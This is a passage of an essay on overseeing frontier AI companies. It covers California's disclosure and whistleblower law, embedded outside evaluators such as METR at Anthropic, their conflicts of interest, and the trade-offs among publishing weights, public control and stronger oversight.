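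California's frontier AI law already requires some disclosure from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries partly close the gap around internal models, but they go to the state, not the public.

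The law lets companies withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they explain the omissions in general terms. This separates facts about a model from the means of copying it. The law's penalties are weak, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, which Meta takes in from advertising in a little over two minutes. Illinois has passed its own law on frontier AI.

California also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Employees are the most likely to know when a company's published report is false, and companies have tried to keep them quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the press reported it. California's protection covers only employees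 whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer who came across a hidden model by accident might not qualify.

The newest tool is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research also has an interest here, because it is one of OpenAI's four evaluators. Its argument is still sound, since no test of a finished model can show how a company used earlier versions.

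In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see more of this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic and other companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement they signed in September.

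Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has less access and needs approval to publish.

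These terms show that a company can let outsiders examine its conduct without letting them copy its technology. Each evaluator is one more insider who could leak, but six people add little to the risk at a company with thousands of employees. Six may be too few, though. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the evaluators will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and that some things will go unreviewed.

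A more serious problem is that the companies choose their evaluators. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose access, and other companies may not invite it. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. No such body inspects AI evaluators.

### Openness, public control or stronger oversight?

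Many people trust neither companies nor governments with AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults, published in April 2025, 59 percent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In a 25-country survey that Pew published later that year, 37 percent of people in the median country trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27 percent trusted China. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, neither asked about publishing weights, and the second did not include people in China.

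Publishing a model's weights weakens an American company's control over it but also gives the Chinese government access to it, so openness can't satisfy someone who distrusts both. Publication works best against concentrated power when many people have enough compute to use the weights, several developers publish strong models, and defenders have already fixed the most dangerous weaknesses. It doesn't limit a company's control over models the company never releases, unless the law forces publication.

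Public control would take the decisions away from the company. The government could own the data centres, as Nevo proposes, or run the whole project. It could then pay for better security than a company would, and it wouldn't have to maximise profit. But public control would put the model in the hands of the same officials who run the army and the police. Kokotajlo fears this combination, in which a president who knows about a secret project treats anyone who reveals it as a traitor. Public control would need informed legislators, judges who can enforce limits, and more than one agency with access in order to work, but secret programmes have often had few of these checks.

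Stronger oversight fits this double distrust better, because it subjects the company to more scrutiny without giving China the model. It also requires less public trust than public control does, since the company, the evaluators and the state can each expose the others. But voluntary access isn't enough, given what happened to Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The law would have to guarantee access, stop companies from dismissing evaluators for unwelcome findings, and let a regulator halt the use of a model that fails, even if the company uses it only internally.

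Even good American oversight would mainly serve Americans. People abroad could read METR's reports, but they don't elect the legislators who write the rules, and the reports would not have stopped them from losing access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Foreign governments could bargain for guaranteed service or for evaluators of their own. China's citizens have the least protection. They can't learn from American oversight what their own government does with a model, whether it built the model or stole it.
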